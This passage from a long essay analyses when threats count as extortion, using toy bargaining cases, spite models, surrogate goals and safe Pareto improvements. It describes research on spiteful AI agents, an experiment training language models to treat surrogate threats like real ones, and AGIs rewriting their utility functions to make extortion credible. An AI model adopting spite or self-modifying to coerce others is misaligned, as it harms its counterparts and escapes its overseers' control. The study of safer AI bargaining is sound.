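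He also describes a photographer who sells an adulterous couple the pictures he took of them. This looks like pure blackmail, but he may be charging a reasonable fee for suppressing his own work if the couple merely wandered into a picture of somebody else. The case for calling it blackmail is stronger if he spends his afternoons in places where such couples tend to meet. Armstrong thinks that norms largely settle what people treat as the default, and that having a norm everybody knows matters more than choosing exactly the right one, because people can then adjust their expectations to it.

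### Whether the demand is wrong and whether to pay

Much of this disagreement comes from using one word to answer both whether the demand wrongs the target and whether the target should pay. A moral baseline seems right for the first question. The second depends on what the threatener will do, and on what she and others would have done if they had expected a refusal. The handout on Nozick nearly separates the two questions when it suggests keeping the baseline morally neutral and calling the slave owner's proposal an immoral offer.

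The strong bandits wrong the farmers, even though the farmers may be wise to pay. Conversely, a target may have reason to resist a threat that does not wrong him. Another commenter imagined two flatmates who value a clean home about equally, although one of them has been doing all the chores. She announces that she will stop unless they share the work. Suppose she would rather clean alone than live in a mess, so that stopping would hurt her too and its only purpose would be to get him to help. Her ultimatum then meets all three tests, and he may well wish he had committed in advance to never doing any chores, but few people would say that she was wronging him.

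Accounts of what makes coercion wrong divide over these cases in much the same way. Grant Lamond argues that the distinctive wrong of a threat is proposing to do something "because it is unwelcome to the recipient", which is almost the disvalue test. Like that test, it doesn't cover bandits who kill for wheat, since they aren't killing the farmers because the farmers mind. Mitchell Berman holds that threatening is wrong when carrying out the threat would be wrong. On his view, the bandits' threat is wrong and the striking flatmate's isn't, but this doesn't settle what the farmers should do.

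The farmers' decision depends on details that have little to do with guilt. Once they hand over 50 sacks, the bandits have no reason to come back for the remaining 50, because a fight would still cost them 60. If fighting cost only 30, the bandits could take the first half, then kill the farmers and gain another 20, so paying would not protect the farmers. The farmers also need to know how many other gangs would hear about the payment. The reader who thought dath ilan would give in to the bandits compared this with the lavish hospitality of the ancient Greeks, which might make sense if something else kept the number of armed guests low. Another reader doubted this account of Greek hospitality, because the stories are usually about nobles who could have repelled a few bandits.

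### Claiming that the harm would happen anyway

Suppose the farmers pay gangs that would profit from killing them and refuse all others. The weak gang would lose 20 sacks by fighting and gains nothing by passing by, but it gets 50 if it can pass for the strong gang. It loses nothing by saying that it would happily kill them for the wheat, so every gang will say so. One reader of the bandit exchange objected that bandits should always act as if they are willing to kill, which leaves farmers guessing whether to call their bluff. "Don't give in to threats" is then no longer a simple rule, because the farmers have to estimate how much a gang they don't know would lose by fighting.

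The pretence is familiar in diplomacy. Jon Elster (2005), in *L'usage stratégique de l'argumentation*, observes that negotiators often present their threats as warnings, replacing a statement of what they intend to do with an equivalent statement of fact. In one of Armstrong's examples, a negotiator says he is happy with the terms but isn't sure he can control the army when it arrives. In another, a negotiator says he will try to talk to his president, but the president is crazy, and he asks the other side to give him something to work with. Both are trying to move the default to one in which the disaster will happen by itself and the negotiator is trying to prevent it.

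A negotiator who claims he can't restrain his army also makes himself look less guilty. Anderson compares a false warning that someone else will attack you with a bluff that the speaker will attack you himself. Both are lies, and they may frighten you equally, but the bluff is generally the more serious wrong, roughly as robbery is more serious than fraud. The negotiator therefore gets the pressure of a threat while risking only the blame for a false warning.

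### Evidence about what the threatener would have done

The farmers could be wrong about the bandits in two ways. A weak gang might be bluffing about what it will do, and would leave if the farmers refused. Or it might have committed itself to killing anyone who refuses, even at a loss of 20 sacks, and be lying only about what it would have done if nobody could pay. Once at the gate, the committed gang is as dangerous as the strong one, but it wouldn't have come to a village it knew would refuse.

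Most of what makes a threat believable doesn't help distinguish the committed gang from the strong one. The factors Anderson lists include whether the threatener is able to do the harm, whether he resembles people who have done it before, whether the target could easily evade it or retaliate, and whether payment would stop him. A record of burning villages that refused to pay shows that a gang carries out its threats, but not that it would have burned those villages anyway.

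Better evidence comes from how the threatener treats people they couldn't hope to influence. Bob can find out whether the music was just as loud before he moved in, or during a month when the neighbour knew he was away. The farmers can ask whether the gang has ever attacked a village without making a demand first. A lender that routinely repossesses abandoned houses probably has a reason other than frightening occupants, since those houses have none.

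What the threatener stands to lose or gain is also evidence, especially if the target can check it without relying on her word. An auctioneer can value the house, and the farmers can count the bandits and look at their weapons. The side facing the unruly army can ask who sent it, whether the negotiator has asked anyone to call it back, and whether his government would regret an attack. If he sent the army himself after the talks began, its arrival is hard to accept as part of the default.

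American law draws this line for employers. In one of the disputes behind *NLRB v. Gissel Packing Co.* (1969), a company never directly threatened to close its plant if the workers chose a union, but the National Labor Relations Board concluded that its statements had given them that impression. The Supreme Court sided with the Board and held that an employer could predict a closure only on the basis of objective fact, and only as a probable consequence beyond his control or as a decision he had already made. The company failed this standard partly because it admitted it had no basis for blaming unions for other plant closings in the area.

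A determined extortionist can manufacture some of this evidence. If the neighbour knows that Bob will ask about the month he was away, the neighbour can pass for a music lover by playing every night of that month, at $2 a night for electricity. Six successful $10 demands would cover that. By contrast, a gang that loses 20 sacks every time it attacks without warning has to collect 50 from somebody else fairly often for its reputation to make up for the losses. This kind of evidence is therefore most reliable when carrying out the harm means a large loss for anyone who doesn't actually want what it brings.

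## Agents that enjoy harming or punishing

In the version where seeing Bob ruined is worth $800 to Alice, she wants the harm itself. The bandits want wheat and the music lover wants music, and they don't care whether anyone suffers for it. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, call an agent spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it is intrinsically motivated to frustrate other agents' preferences, meaning that it wants to do so for its own sake, whatever else it might gain.

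They wrote with conflict between AI systems in mind, but the forms of spite they describe are familiar from people. Generalized spite is a wish to frustrate others indiscriminately. They think its extreme form, a wish to do great harm to people unconditionally, is rare in humans. Vengefulness, a wish to harm those who have wronged you or broken some norm, is very common. Group-specific spite is aimed at members of a particular group, and seems to have played a large part in historical genocides.

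Someone who punishes only as a means to an end isn't spiteful by this definition. For example, a shopkeeper might prosecute every shoplifter to deter theft, and take no pleasure in it. She would let a thief go if he was emigrating tomorrow and nobody would hear about it, but a vengeful shopkeeper would still want him punished. People who say they punish to deter often behave more like the vengeful shopkeeper. According to a 2019 review by Jackson, Choi and Gelfand that Macé and colleagues quote, people choose punishments more to match the offence than to prevent the next one. In economic games, people also take revenge on partners they know they won't meet again.

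### How much spite makes a threat sincere

Economists often represent spite with a single number. Levine (1998), in *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiment*, has each player care about their own money plus some weight times the other player's money. The weight is positive for an altruist and negative for a spiteful player. For Alice, we can write

utility = Alice's money − a × Bob's money,

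where a measures her spite. If a is 0, she is an ordinary extortionist. If a is 0.08, every dollar Bob loses is worth 8 cents to her, so his whole $10,000 is worth $800, as before. The figures below are only an illustration. Real malice need not grow in a straight line with the victim's losses.

Suppose first that Alice can't make a demand. Pressing the button costs her $500 and takes $10,000 from Bob, so it changes her utility by 10,000a − 500. If a is above 0.05, this change is positive and she presses the button.

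Suppose Bob offers her a payment p to leave him alone. She gains p and he loses p, so the payment is worth p(1 + a) to her. She is willing to take it instead of pressing if p(1 + a) is at least 10,000a − 500, so the least she will accept is (10,000a − 500)/(1 + a).

| Alice's spite (a) | Her gain from pressing unprompted | Least payment she accepts | Total payment after which she no longer wants to press |
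|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | −$200 | Any | None needed |
| 0.08 | $300 | $278 | $3,750 |
| 0.2 | $1,500 | $1,250 | $7,500 |
| 1 | $9,500 | $4,750 | $9,500 |
| 10 | $99,500 | $9,045 | $9,950 |

When a is 0.08, she would accept slightly less than the $300 she would gain by pressing the button, because she also enjoys watching Bob lose the money. As a grows, the smallest payment she would accept approaches $10,000 but never reaches it, so however much she hates him, there is some payment that both of them prefer to his ruin. But if a is above about 0.17, she would rather press the button than take the $1,000 she originally asked for.

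The threshold of 0.05 is what Alice loses by carrying out the harm, divided by what Bob loses. Baumann's *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* uses the inverse of this ratio, which is 20 for Alice's button, as one measure of how well extortion is likely to work. When the threatener loses little and the target loses a lot, ordinary extortion is easier, and it also takes very little spite to make a threat sincere. If the button wiped out all of Alice's own money, a would have to be above 1, meaning she would have to care more about Bob losing a dollar than about keeping one herself.

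Spite also matters below the threshold. At 0.03, pressing effectively costs Alice $200 instead of $500, so she needs less commitment to make her threat credible. Macé and colleagues worry about spite partly because a spiteful agent enjoys the other side's losses and so minds conflict less.

Above the threshold, Alice needs no commitment to make her threat credible. An uncommitted threat is usually called empty because carrying it out would leave the threatener worse off, a reason *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) states formally. At 0.08, Alice instead gains $300 by carrying out her threat, so she isn't bluffing and will go through with it.

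### How the tests come apart

Alice's demand counts as an offer to trade under the costly-execution test if her a is 0.08, because she would press the button by default and doing so leaves her $300 better off than leaving Bob alone. The no-influence test gives the same result, because she would press it even if Bob were deaf and couldn't read.

The result of the disvalue test depends on what "Bob's money" stands for in the formula. Bob's utility equals dollars, so taking his money is the same as frustrating his preferences. If Alice is spiteful in the sense that Macé and colleagues define, she cares about his preferences rather than his money. She would have kept her $500 if Bob had taken a vow of poverty and been glad to lose everything. The disvalue test therefore still counts her demand as extortion.

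But Alice might instead have a taste for a particular harm, such as emptying bank accounts, and would press the button even if Bob welcomed it. Her demand then meets none of the three tests. Yet Bob, who wants to keep his money, faces the same button and the same loss whatever her motive.

The disvalue test fits the commenter's intuition that a man who enjoys blowing up cars is still blackmailing you, at least if his enjoyment comes from the owners' dismay. The test is much less useful as advice, because a reputation for refusing protects Bob from ordinary extortionists but not from an Alice who wants him miserable, who still gains $300 by pressing.

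### Paying someone who would enjoy the harm

If Alice's hatred is an unengineered preference, meaning that nobody, including Alice, produced it to influence others, the case for paying her is simple. As before, Bob is $9,000 better off paying $1,000 than being ruined, and Alice also gains $780, counting her pleasure at his paying. Alice presses the button if she foresees refusal, whereas the blackmailer in Mechanical Blackmail leaves known refusers alone. So even an agent that chooses its policy taking into account how others will predict it seems to do better by paying her.

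Paying Alice $1,000 does not by itself protect Bob. He still has $9,000, and ruining him would still be worth $720 to her at a cost of $500, so she would like to take the money and press the button anyway. At 0.08 per dollar he loses, she would stop wanting to press it only once he was down to $6,250, when his ruin would be worth exactly what it costs her. Bob should therefore insist that she hand over the button, or he should find some other way to bind her.

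Bob ends up in the same position if he can only buy one reprieve at a time. Suppose Alice comes back every year and he always pays the least she will accept. He pays $278, then $257, then $238, and his payments add up to nearly $3,750 before she is content to leave him alone.

Alice will probably ask for more than the minimum she would accept. Bob prefers any payment below $10,000 to ruin, so they have a lot to haggle over. But her hatred explains only her refusal of offers below $278. If he offers $500, accepting is worth $540 to her and pressing is worth $300. If she refused and pressed, she would give up $240 worth of satisfaction, and her only reason to threaten this is to get a higher offer. So a sincere preference backs the first $278 of her demand, and the rest is hard bargaining, which Bob can resist as he would resist a stubborn car dealer.

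Bob doesn't know a, however. In Levine's model the weight is private information and varies from person to person, and Alice, like the weak gang of bandits, has good reason to exaggerate hers. If Bob offers $300 because he thinks a is 0.08 and it is really 0.2, she ruins him. If a is really 0.03 and she has to press the button occasionally to convince him it is 0.08, each press costs her only $200, so having a little real spite makes it cheaper for her to fake more.

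Paying Alice also affects what other people do. It can't create their hatred of Bob if they already have it, but it can encourage them to threaten him. Suppose Alice has to spend $400 to build the button. Building it and ruining Bob would cost her $900 for $800 worth of pleasure, so she wouldn't bother. If she expects him to pay $1,000, she builds it and comes out $680 ahead. Once the button exists, she sincerely prefers pressing it to leaving him alone. As with the bandits who had already spent their supplies on the journey, her demand looks like trade only if we start measuring after she has built the button.

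Several sadists may threaten the same person at once. *Factors of extortion scenarios* discusses "threat auctions", in which rival extortionists outbid each other with ever larger threats. Baumann tentatively expects these to work badly, since a target who can't afford to pay everyone has more reason to pay no one. Ordinary extortionists would then give up, but sadists wouldn't, and Bob gains nothing by paying one of them if another will ruin him regardless.

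Finally, on a moral baseline, Alice is threatening Bob, as the bandits were threatening the farmers, even if he would be wise to pay. The moral objection also concerns the effect on other people. If Alice is limited only by money, Bob's $1,000 will pay for the ruin of two strangers, who have a strong interest in his refusing but haven't been consulted.

Retaliation may be a better answer than paying or refusing. If Bob has his own button and is certain to press it in response, pressing her button costs Alice $2,500 and Bob $11,000. She then presses unprompted only if a is above about 0.23. At 0.08, pressing would lose her a net $1,620, so she leaves him alone, and if she demands money anyway, she is an ordinary extortionist again. A refusal policy works only on people who harm for gain, but retaliation also works on people who harm for pleasure if they value their own money enough.

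### Agents that punish people who break their norms

Most spiteful people want to punish someone for behaving badly, not to ruin a stranger who has done nothing to them. A fixed value of a can't represent this. *A Tractable Model of Reciprocity and Fairness* gives a player the utility m + θy, where m is their own material payoff, y is the other player's, and θ depends partly on how the other player has treated them. Gratitude makes θ positive and resentment makes it negative.

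The Ultimatum Game suggests that a responder's weight, a, varies with what the proposer could have offered. With a fixed weight, he would reject $2 out of $10 whenever a was above 0.25, whether or not she could have offered more. Real responders reject that offer much less often when she couldn't. Levine allows for a similar effect by making each player's weight depend on how altruistic or spiteful they believe the other player to be.

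Suppose Alice detests people who keep cockerels, and Bob keeps one. Her θ towards him is −0.08, and she will press the button unless he pays her $1,000. She would press it even if the cockerel owner couldn't hear her, so her demand fails the costly-execution and no-influence tests and meets the disvalue test, as the sadist's did. Unlike in the sadist's case, Bob could have avoided the threat by not keeping a cockerel. Whether he should have to is a question about the norm, which the tests don't cover.

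Baumann's account of retaliation helps a little here. *Factors of extortion scenarios* defines retaliation as harm that an agent does on condition that the other party has done something harmful or uncooperative. Baumann suggests that people find it more legitimate than extortion because most of them are better off in a world where retaliation is possible. He applies this to laws that punish people for failing to help in an emergency. A pure egoist wouldn't help by default, so the law technically extorts help from him, but the average person benefits from it. A norm against poisoning wells easily passes this test, while Alice's norm against cockerels might not, though her neighbours may think it does.

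Now suppose the norm is that people must give Alice what she asks for. She has nothing against Bob until he refuses her. His refusal enrages her, θ drops to −0.08, and she sincerely wants to press the button. The result of the costly-execution test now depends on which of her preferences we use. Ruining him is $300 better than leaving everyone's money where it was by her angry preferences, but $500 worse by the calm preferences she would have had in the default. It seems right to use the calm ones, because she wouldn't be angry if she had never made the demand. The no-influence test avoids the problem. If Alice knows that Bob can't hear her, he can't defy her, so she never gets angry or presses the button.

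This matters to Bob because he can deter the Alice who hates defiance. If she can foresee, while she is still calm, that a man who always refuses will send her into a rage that costs her $500, she does better not to make the demand. The usual reason for refusing, that it deters threats, therefore applies to her but not to the sadist or the enemy of cockerels, even though all three want equally to press the button when the time comes.

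### Giving the threatener something harmless to threaten

A target who can't deter a threat or be sure of satisfying the threatener might try to make the threatened outcome less harmful. One way is to adopt a surrogate goal, which means coming to care about preventing something harmless as much as preventing the real harm, in the hope that threateners will threaten the harmless thing instead. According to Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Yudkowsky independently arrived at a similar one. Baumann named it in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2017), which gives the example of an agent that comes to dread the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across.

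Suppose Bob comes to dislike Alice burning $500 of her own money as much as he dislikes losing his $10,000. Both threats then frighten him equally, and each would cost her $500 to carry out. If she has no interest in his ruin, making the harmless threat slightly cheaper is enough to steer her towards it. For example, Bob might become just as upset about her burning $490. He still pays as often as he did before, so he saves no money that way. But if he refuses and she carries out her threat, she burns her own money and he keeps his $10,000.

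Baumann wants the change in what Bob cares about to leave threats about as attractive to threateners as before. If the change made threats less profitable, threateners might punish Bob for making it by targeting what he originally cared about. He would receive more threats if it made them more profitable.

A surrogate goal can fail even with an ordinary extortionist. Alice might threaten both the surrogate and the real harm to increase the pressure on Bob. Baumann suggests a surrogate with no upper limit, such as a sphere that is worse the larger it is, so that she can raise the stakes without returning to the real harm. The surrogate also fails if Alice doesn't believe that Bob really cares about it. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann points out that people judge what an agent values largely by watching what it does. A surrogate that rarely comes up won't interfere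 with the rest of Bob's life, but it also gives him few chances to show that he cares about it.

Yudkowsky objected that an agent with such a goal would want to get rid of it. If platinum spheres only ever appear as threats, the simplest defence is to stop minding them. In a comment on Baumann's post, he preferred a surrogate that happens naturally often enough to be worth preventing and takes few resources to prevent. This would presumably also make the goal more credible, since other people could watch the agent acting on it.

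### An experiment with language models

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tried to give surrogate goals to agents run by language models. They wrote 101 scenarios with GPT-4's help and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company, ScamCo, threatens to spend money spreading damaging rumours about a restaurant owner unless he buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the same amount of its own money instead. Each scenario also has a pointless version, in which the threatener would spend the money on something irrelevant, such as baking pineapple pizzas.

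The aim was for a model to give in to the burning threat exactly as often as it had originally given in to the real one, while ignoring the pointless threat and otherwise behaving as before. The researchers sampled 20 answers per scenario and compared four methods:

- Instructions: a prompt explains surrogate goals and tells the model to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning: further training teaches the model to answer burning threats as it answers real ones.
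- Three steps: the model detects a burning threat, translates it into the corresponding real threat, and responds to the translation, each in a separate conversation.
- Three steps with a model specially trained to do the translation.

The three-step method uses separate conversations because a model told that the threat is harmless might be less likely to give in. The model that makes the decision receives only the real threat.

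Fine-tuning came closest to the original rates of giving in, with the three-step method just behind and plain instructions much worse. But the three-step method had the smallest side effects in 1,216 further scenarios where the model could stop money from burning but nobody was threatening anyone. It shifted the models' choices by at most 1–5%, depending on the model. Fine-tuning shifted them by about 9%, and plain instructions by a little over 5% if the model reasoned in writing before answering and by more than 10% if it didn't.

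The experiment used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which are now very old, and newer models may well do better with plain instructions. GPT-3.5 refused so many translations that the three-step method produced usable answers in only 55 of the 101 scenarios. The models also needed some coaching for the experiment to work, because in early trials some never gave in to any threat, and even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones.

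So a target can be made to treat a harmless threat much like a real one. The experiment didn't test whether threateners would then switch to the harmless threat, since none of them had to choose between the two. Oesterheld and colleagues assume that the threatener would otherwise have no interest in doing the harm, and that the two threats are equally burdensome to it. Alice at 0.08 violates the first assumption and may well violate the second.

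### Surrogate goals against a spiteful threatener

If Alice enjoys a particular harm, such as Bob's poverty, the surrogate goal fails. Burning $500 costs her $500 and gives her no pleasure, whereas pressing the button leaves her $300 ahead. In its 2026 research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies conflict between AI systems, expects a threatener to switch to the surrogate threat when carrying it out would cost her less than carrying out the original. For this Alice, it would cost $800 more. Bob would need a surrogate that contained whatever she enjoys. For example, he could offer an arsonist an empty shed to burn, but that would be a trade, which he could make without changing his own goals.

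The case where Alice enjoys frustrating preferences is more promising. If Bob really minds the burning as much as his own ruin, Alice enjoys both equally, and each is now worth $300 to her after costs. If she has only $500 to spend, a small discount on the burning will lead her to choose it over ruining him, even if she never makes a demand.

But if Alice has $1,000 to spend, she will do both. An ordinary extortionist carries out as little harm as she needs to, because harming people uses up her resources. Alice carries out every harm she considers worth the money, so the surrogate gives her one more way to frustrate Bob. It protects his money only if her means are limited or if she tires of frustrating him after the first success.

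It also matters whose preferences Alice wants to frustrate. In the experiment, the surrogate goal belongs to an AI agent acting on somebody's behalf. If Bob uses such an agent and Alice hates Bob himself, she knows that burning money upsets only the agent, so she presses the button. If Bob has changed his own preferences instead, burning money satisfies her, but he now suffers over the burned money as much as he would have over his savings, so the result is harmless only by his old preferences.

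Baumann also suggests choosing a surrogate whose violation would be good by the original preferences, though he thinks this variant is especially brittle. For example, Bob could learn to hate the idea of Alice giving $500 to a hospital. If this worked, Alice would donate the money out of spite, and the hospital would benefit.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are one example of a safe Pareto improvement, which is a change to the way agents bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off whatever their original strategies were. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) studies a version called renegotiation, in which the agents bargain as they otherwise would, but agree to replace a wasteful outcome with one that is better for all of them. For example, they might accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one.

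Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, illustrate the idea with Chicken, a game in which two players each choose to dare or swerve. They get −9 each if both dare and 3 each if both swerve. If only one dares, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. Instead of playing for real, the players write their choices on paper and commit to carrying out an outcome that depends on what they wrote. Every payoff is halved and then raised by 2.5:

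| Choices | Original payoffs | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9 and −9 | −2 and −2 |
| One dares, one swerves | 5 and 1 | 5 and 3 |
| Both swerve | 3 and 3 | 4 and 4 |

No payoff is lower in the new game, and the players don't have to agree on who would have won the old one. But the argument requires them to play the new game as they would have played the old one. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) states the two assumptions behind this: players never choose an action if another is better for them whatever the others do, and they play games with the same structure in the same way.

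Both assumptions concern what the players really want. Suppose the payoffs in the table are only dollars, and the player who dares is spiteful. When she dares and the other player swerves, she gets $5 in either game, but he gets $3 in the new one instead of $1, so any spite makes her worse off in the new game. The same happens if Alice and Bob agree to replace his ruin with burning $500. In dollars, he gains $10,000 and she loses nothing. But if Alice enjoys his poverty, she goes from a net gain worth $300 to a net loss of $500.

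To leave Alice better off, an agreement therefore has to compensate her for the pleasure she gives up. She and Bob could agree that whenever she would have ruined him, he will pay her $300 instead. This is worth $324 to her, slightly more than ruining him, and it saves him $9,700. But refusing her demand for $1,000 would then cost him only $300, so he would always refuse. Alice might not sign the agreement, because she can foresee this.

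The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda treats this as a general problem. Agents may bargain harder once they know that a safe Pareto improvement will soften the consequences, and their counterparts may then decline to take part. One proposed solution is participation independence, which means that an agent makes the same demands it would have made if its counterpart hadn't taken part. Bob would have to show Alice that he will give in just as often as he would if refusal still led to ruin. Even then, he would be rewarding a sadist, which may influence other sadists.

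Such arrangements depend on the parties having some interest in common. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that if players can also sell bets on the outcome to outsiders, safe Pareto improvements exist essentially whenever the game isn't constant-sum, meaning that the players' payoffs don't always add up to the same total. Alice still likes money, so she and Bob can both gain. If she wanted only to frustrate Bob, they couldn't, because any outcome that was better for him would be worse for her. As a grows, Alice gets closer to that case, and the least she will accept approaches everything Bob has.

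## Agents that change themselves, or build others, to want the harm

If Alice already hates Bob, he does better to pay her, because refusing has no deterrent effect. Her hatred therefore earns her $1,000, so an ordinary extortionist who notices this has a reason to become someone who hates him.

Suppose Alice starts with no interest in Bob's ruin, so that her spite, a, is 0. She then changes herself, perhaps with a drug or by brooding for months on Bob's faults, until a is 0.08. The argument that this defeats the tests has five steps:

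1. Alice can give herself the new preference, and Bob can see that she has it.
2. Once she has it, she would rather press the button than leave Bob alone, because pressing costs her $500 and gives her pleasure worth $800.
3. She would therefore press it if nobody could make demands, and she would press it if Bob were deaf and couldn't read. By the costly-execution and no-influence tests, her demand is an offer to trade.
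4. Bob refuses extortion but accepts good trades, so he pays her $1,000 to hand over the button.
5. Alice foresaw all this. She is $1,000 richer than if she had stayed as she was, so the change was worth making by the preferences she had when she made it.

If the steps hold, the change benefits Alice because Bob relies on the tests. If she had expected him to refuse regardless of how she felt about him, she would not have changed her feelings.

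In an online discussion of how *planecrash* uses the word "threat", one commenter presented the threatener's side. A responder in the Ultimatum Game who insists on half could say that he has already altered his brain so that backing down would hurt, and add, "I'm informing you of a past strategic move". On this view his announcement is a warning, not a threat, even though he created the danger himself. The same commenter pointed out that someone else could alter their brain to reject anything under $9 out of $10, and that two such people would both do badly if they met.

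A participant on another forum raised the same objection to the version of the costly-execution test that uses the threatener's best alternative to an agreement. The participant suggested that blackmailers might be able to change their best alternative by modifying themselves or by creating new agents who will then trade with you. The test's defender replied that there is a real difference between offers and threats, but didn't explain whether the old or new preferences should determine the best alternative.

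### Why an agent would give up its own preferences

The first step looks doubtful because agents usually have good reason to keep their preferences. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, consider when an artificial general intelligence, a machine with abilities as broad as a person's, would change its own preferences. Their stock example is a machine that wants only paperclips. If it considers wanting thumbtacks instead, it will judge the change by how many paperclips would result, and it will usually expect fewer.

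The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that an agent may want to change its utility function to make its threats credible. It "might add a term which encourages revenge even if it is costly" and reveal the change to an opponent, who may then decide not to attack. Omohundro's example is defensive, but the same taste for revenge could back up a demand for $1,000 just as well.

Miller and colleagues think three conditions cover most cases of such a change: the agent expects to do better by its old utility function if it changes, it cares how other agents will treat it, and those agents can at least partly observe its utility function. The first condition determines whether the agent changes, but they expect it to hold only when the other two do. Alice meets all three, since she expects $1,000 instead of nothing, the money has to come from Bob, and he can see what she now wants. An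 agent powerful enough that other agents' reactions didn't matter to it would not have this reason to change.

If behaving like a spiteful person makes Alice richer, she could presumably do so without changing her preferences. Miller and colleagues answer that changing the utility function can itself be part of the best behaviour. They imagine a villain who will shoot you, and then destroy everything you value, unless you change what you want. He has a brain scanner, so pretending won't work. Bob has no scanner, but he can work out that Alice, with her old preferences, would have no reason to press after a refusal. She can resolve to press anyway, but his response depends on what he thinks she will want when the time comes.

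The economist Thomas Schelling made much the same point about people in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). He argued that a threat to do something costly fails unless the threatener can "rearrange or display his own incentives" to show that he would have reason to carry it out when the time came. One option is to feign a desire for revenge strong enough to outweigh the damage to himself. Schelling thought this option was probably most available to people who really were vengeful.

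### The old preferences and the new

The sadist in the earlier example had only one set of preferences. This Alice has had two, and they disagree about the button.

| | By her old preferences (a = 0) | By her new preferences (a = 0.08) |
|---|---|---|
| Bob pays $1,000 | +1,000 | +1,080 |
| Bob refuses, Alice presses | −500 | +300 |
| Bob refuses, Alice does not press | 0 | 0 |
| Would she press if Bob couldn't respond? | No | Yes |
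| Would she press if Bob didn't mind? | No | No |
| Tests for extortion met | All three | Disvalue only |

Even after we fix the default, we still have to choose which column to use. If nobody could make demands, Alice would have had no reason to change, so in the default she is her old self and both of them keep their money. But the costly-execution test also depends on whether Bob's ruin is worse for her than the default. The old Alice ranks his ruin $500 below the default, and the new Alice ranks it $300 above.

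The no-influence test has a similar gap, because its result depends on when Bob goes deaf. If he has been deaf since childhood and Alice knows it, she doesn't change herself, and he is safe. If he loses his hearing the day after she changes, she presses the button.

Bob has reason to consider both columns. He can use Alice's new preferences to predict what she will do if he refuses now, and her old ones to judge whether she would have become dangerous if she had expected a refusal. The reason for paying the natural sadist was that a reputation for refusing would have achieved nothing. That reason doesn't apply here, because such a reputation would have prevented the threat. However, the costly-execution and no-influence tests, applied to Alice's new preferences, give the same results in both cases.

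*The Commitment Races problem*, a post about agents that hurry to commit themselves before others do, describes consequentialists in a way that fits someone who looks only at the new column. According to the post, consequentialists, roughly agents who choose each act by its consequences, adapt to whatever incentives other people set up, "regardless of the history of those incentives", and so give in to credible threats unless they care enough about their reputation. The post also describes them as bullies, because they will happily threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate. Both parts of the description fit the argument about Alice, who makes the change because it benefits her, and who benefits because Bob ignores why she made it.

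Judged by her old preferences, the change gains her $1,000 if Bob pays and loses her $500 if he refuses, so it loses money on average if the chance that he pays is less than one third.

### Choosing what to want

Unlike a natural enemy, Alice can choose how much to hate Bob. A spite of 0.08 is a poor choice because she would then take $300 rather than press, so Bob can refuse the $1,000 demand and offer less. To make $1,000 the least she would sincerely accept, she needs a spite of about 0.17.

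Alice has no reason to stop there. Miller and colleagues describe two agents who must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. If one has made any share under $80 unbearable to itself, the other will probably let it have $80. Alice could similarly raise her spite to 4.25, so that she would rather ruin Bob than accept less than $8,000, or 80% of his money. By her old preferences, a refusal from Bob costs her $500 however strong her spite is. The main danger is that Bob may have made a similar change. If two agents both insist on $80 of the $100, neither gets anything.

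Spite also has side effects that the old Alice wouldn't want. The spiteful Alice would still spend money to hurt Bob after he has paid her and taken the button. This makes her blackmail less effective, because her victim needs to believe that she will do the harm if he refuses and won't if he pays.

So a careful Alice would give herself a narrower preference, such as enjoying Bob's ruin only as long as he hasn't paid her. A deaf Bob hasn't paid her either, so she would press the button on him too, and her demand still isn't extortion by the no-influence test. By her old preferences, ruining a deaf Bob would waste $500, but she can avoid this by checking that he can hear before she changes her preferences.

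Alice might instead make it painful to back down. Miller and colleagues suggest that an agent could give itself a strong aversion to breaking its word, which would make both its promises and its threats credible. Suppose that abandoning a threat would feel as bad to Alice as losing $600. If Bob refuses, she presses, because she would rather lose $500 than $600. Her threat is now credible, but it still counts as extortion under the costly-execution test, since pressing leaves her $500 worse off than the default even by her new preferences. It also counts under the no-influence test, because she would have no word to keep if she had never threatened Bob. Only Armstrong's stricter condition, that the threatener would rather back down, excludes her, as it excluded the burglar.

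Most of the commitments that economists discuss are of this kind. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) observes that a player who commits, threatens or promises is usually in effect reducing some of his own payoffs, visibly and irreversibly. In an earlier essay, he describes a house buyer who would pay up to $20,000 but bets a third party $5,000 that he won't pay more than $16,000. Paying $17,000 would then cost him $22,000 in all, so the seller has to take $16,000 or lose the sale. The costly-execution test can still work when Alice lowers her payoff from backing down, but it fails when she raises her payoff from doing the harm.

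A new preference may also be harder to undo than a bet. Schelling points out that the seller could find the third party to the bet and offer them a modest sum to release the buyer, but there is no third party who could release Alice from her hatred.

### Letting the target see the change

If Alice changes and Bob doesn't find out, he takes her for an ordinary extortionist and refuses. She then presses the button, which leaves her $500 poorer and ruins him. A threatener therefore has to give evidence of the commitment along with the threat. As Schelling notes, you can prove you have a loaded gun by showing it, but not just by saying so.

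The old Alice would do even better by faking the change. If Bob believed her, she would get the $1,000, and if he refused, she could leave with her $500. Bob knows this and will want evidence that is hard to fake, which gives her a reason to actually change. Schelling writes in his essay that the truth is more credible than a false claim, and that someone who wants that credibility can make the claim true.

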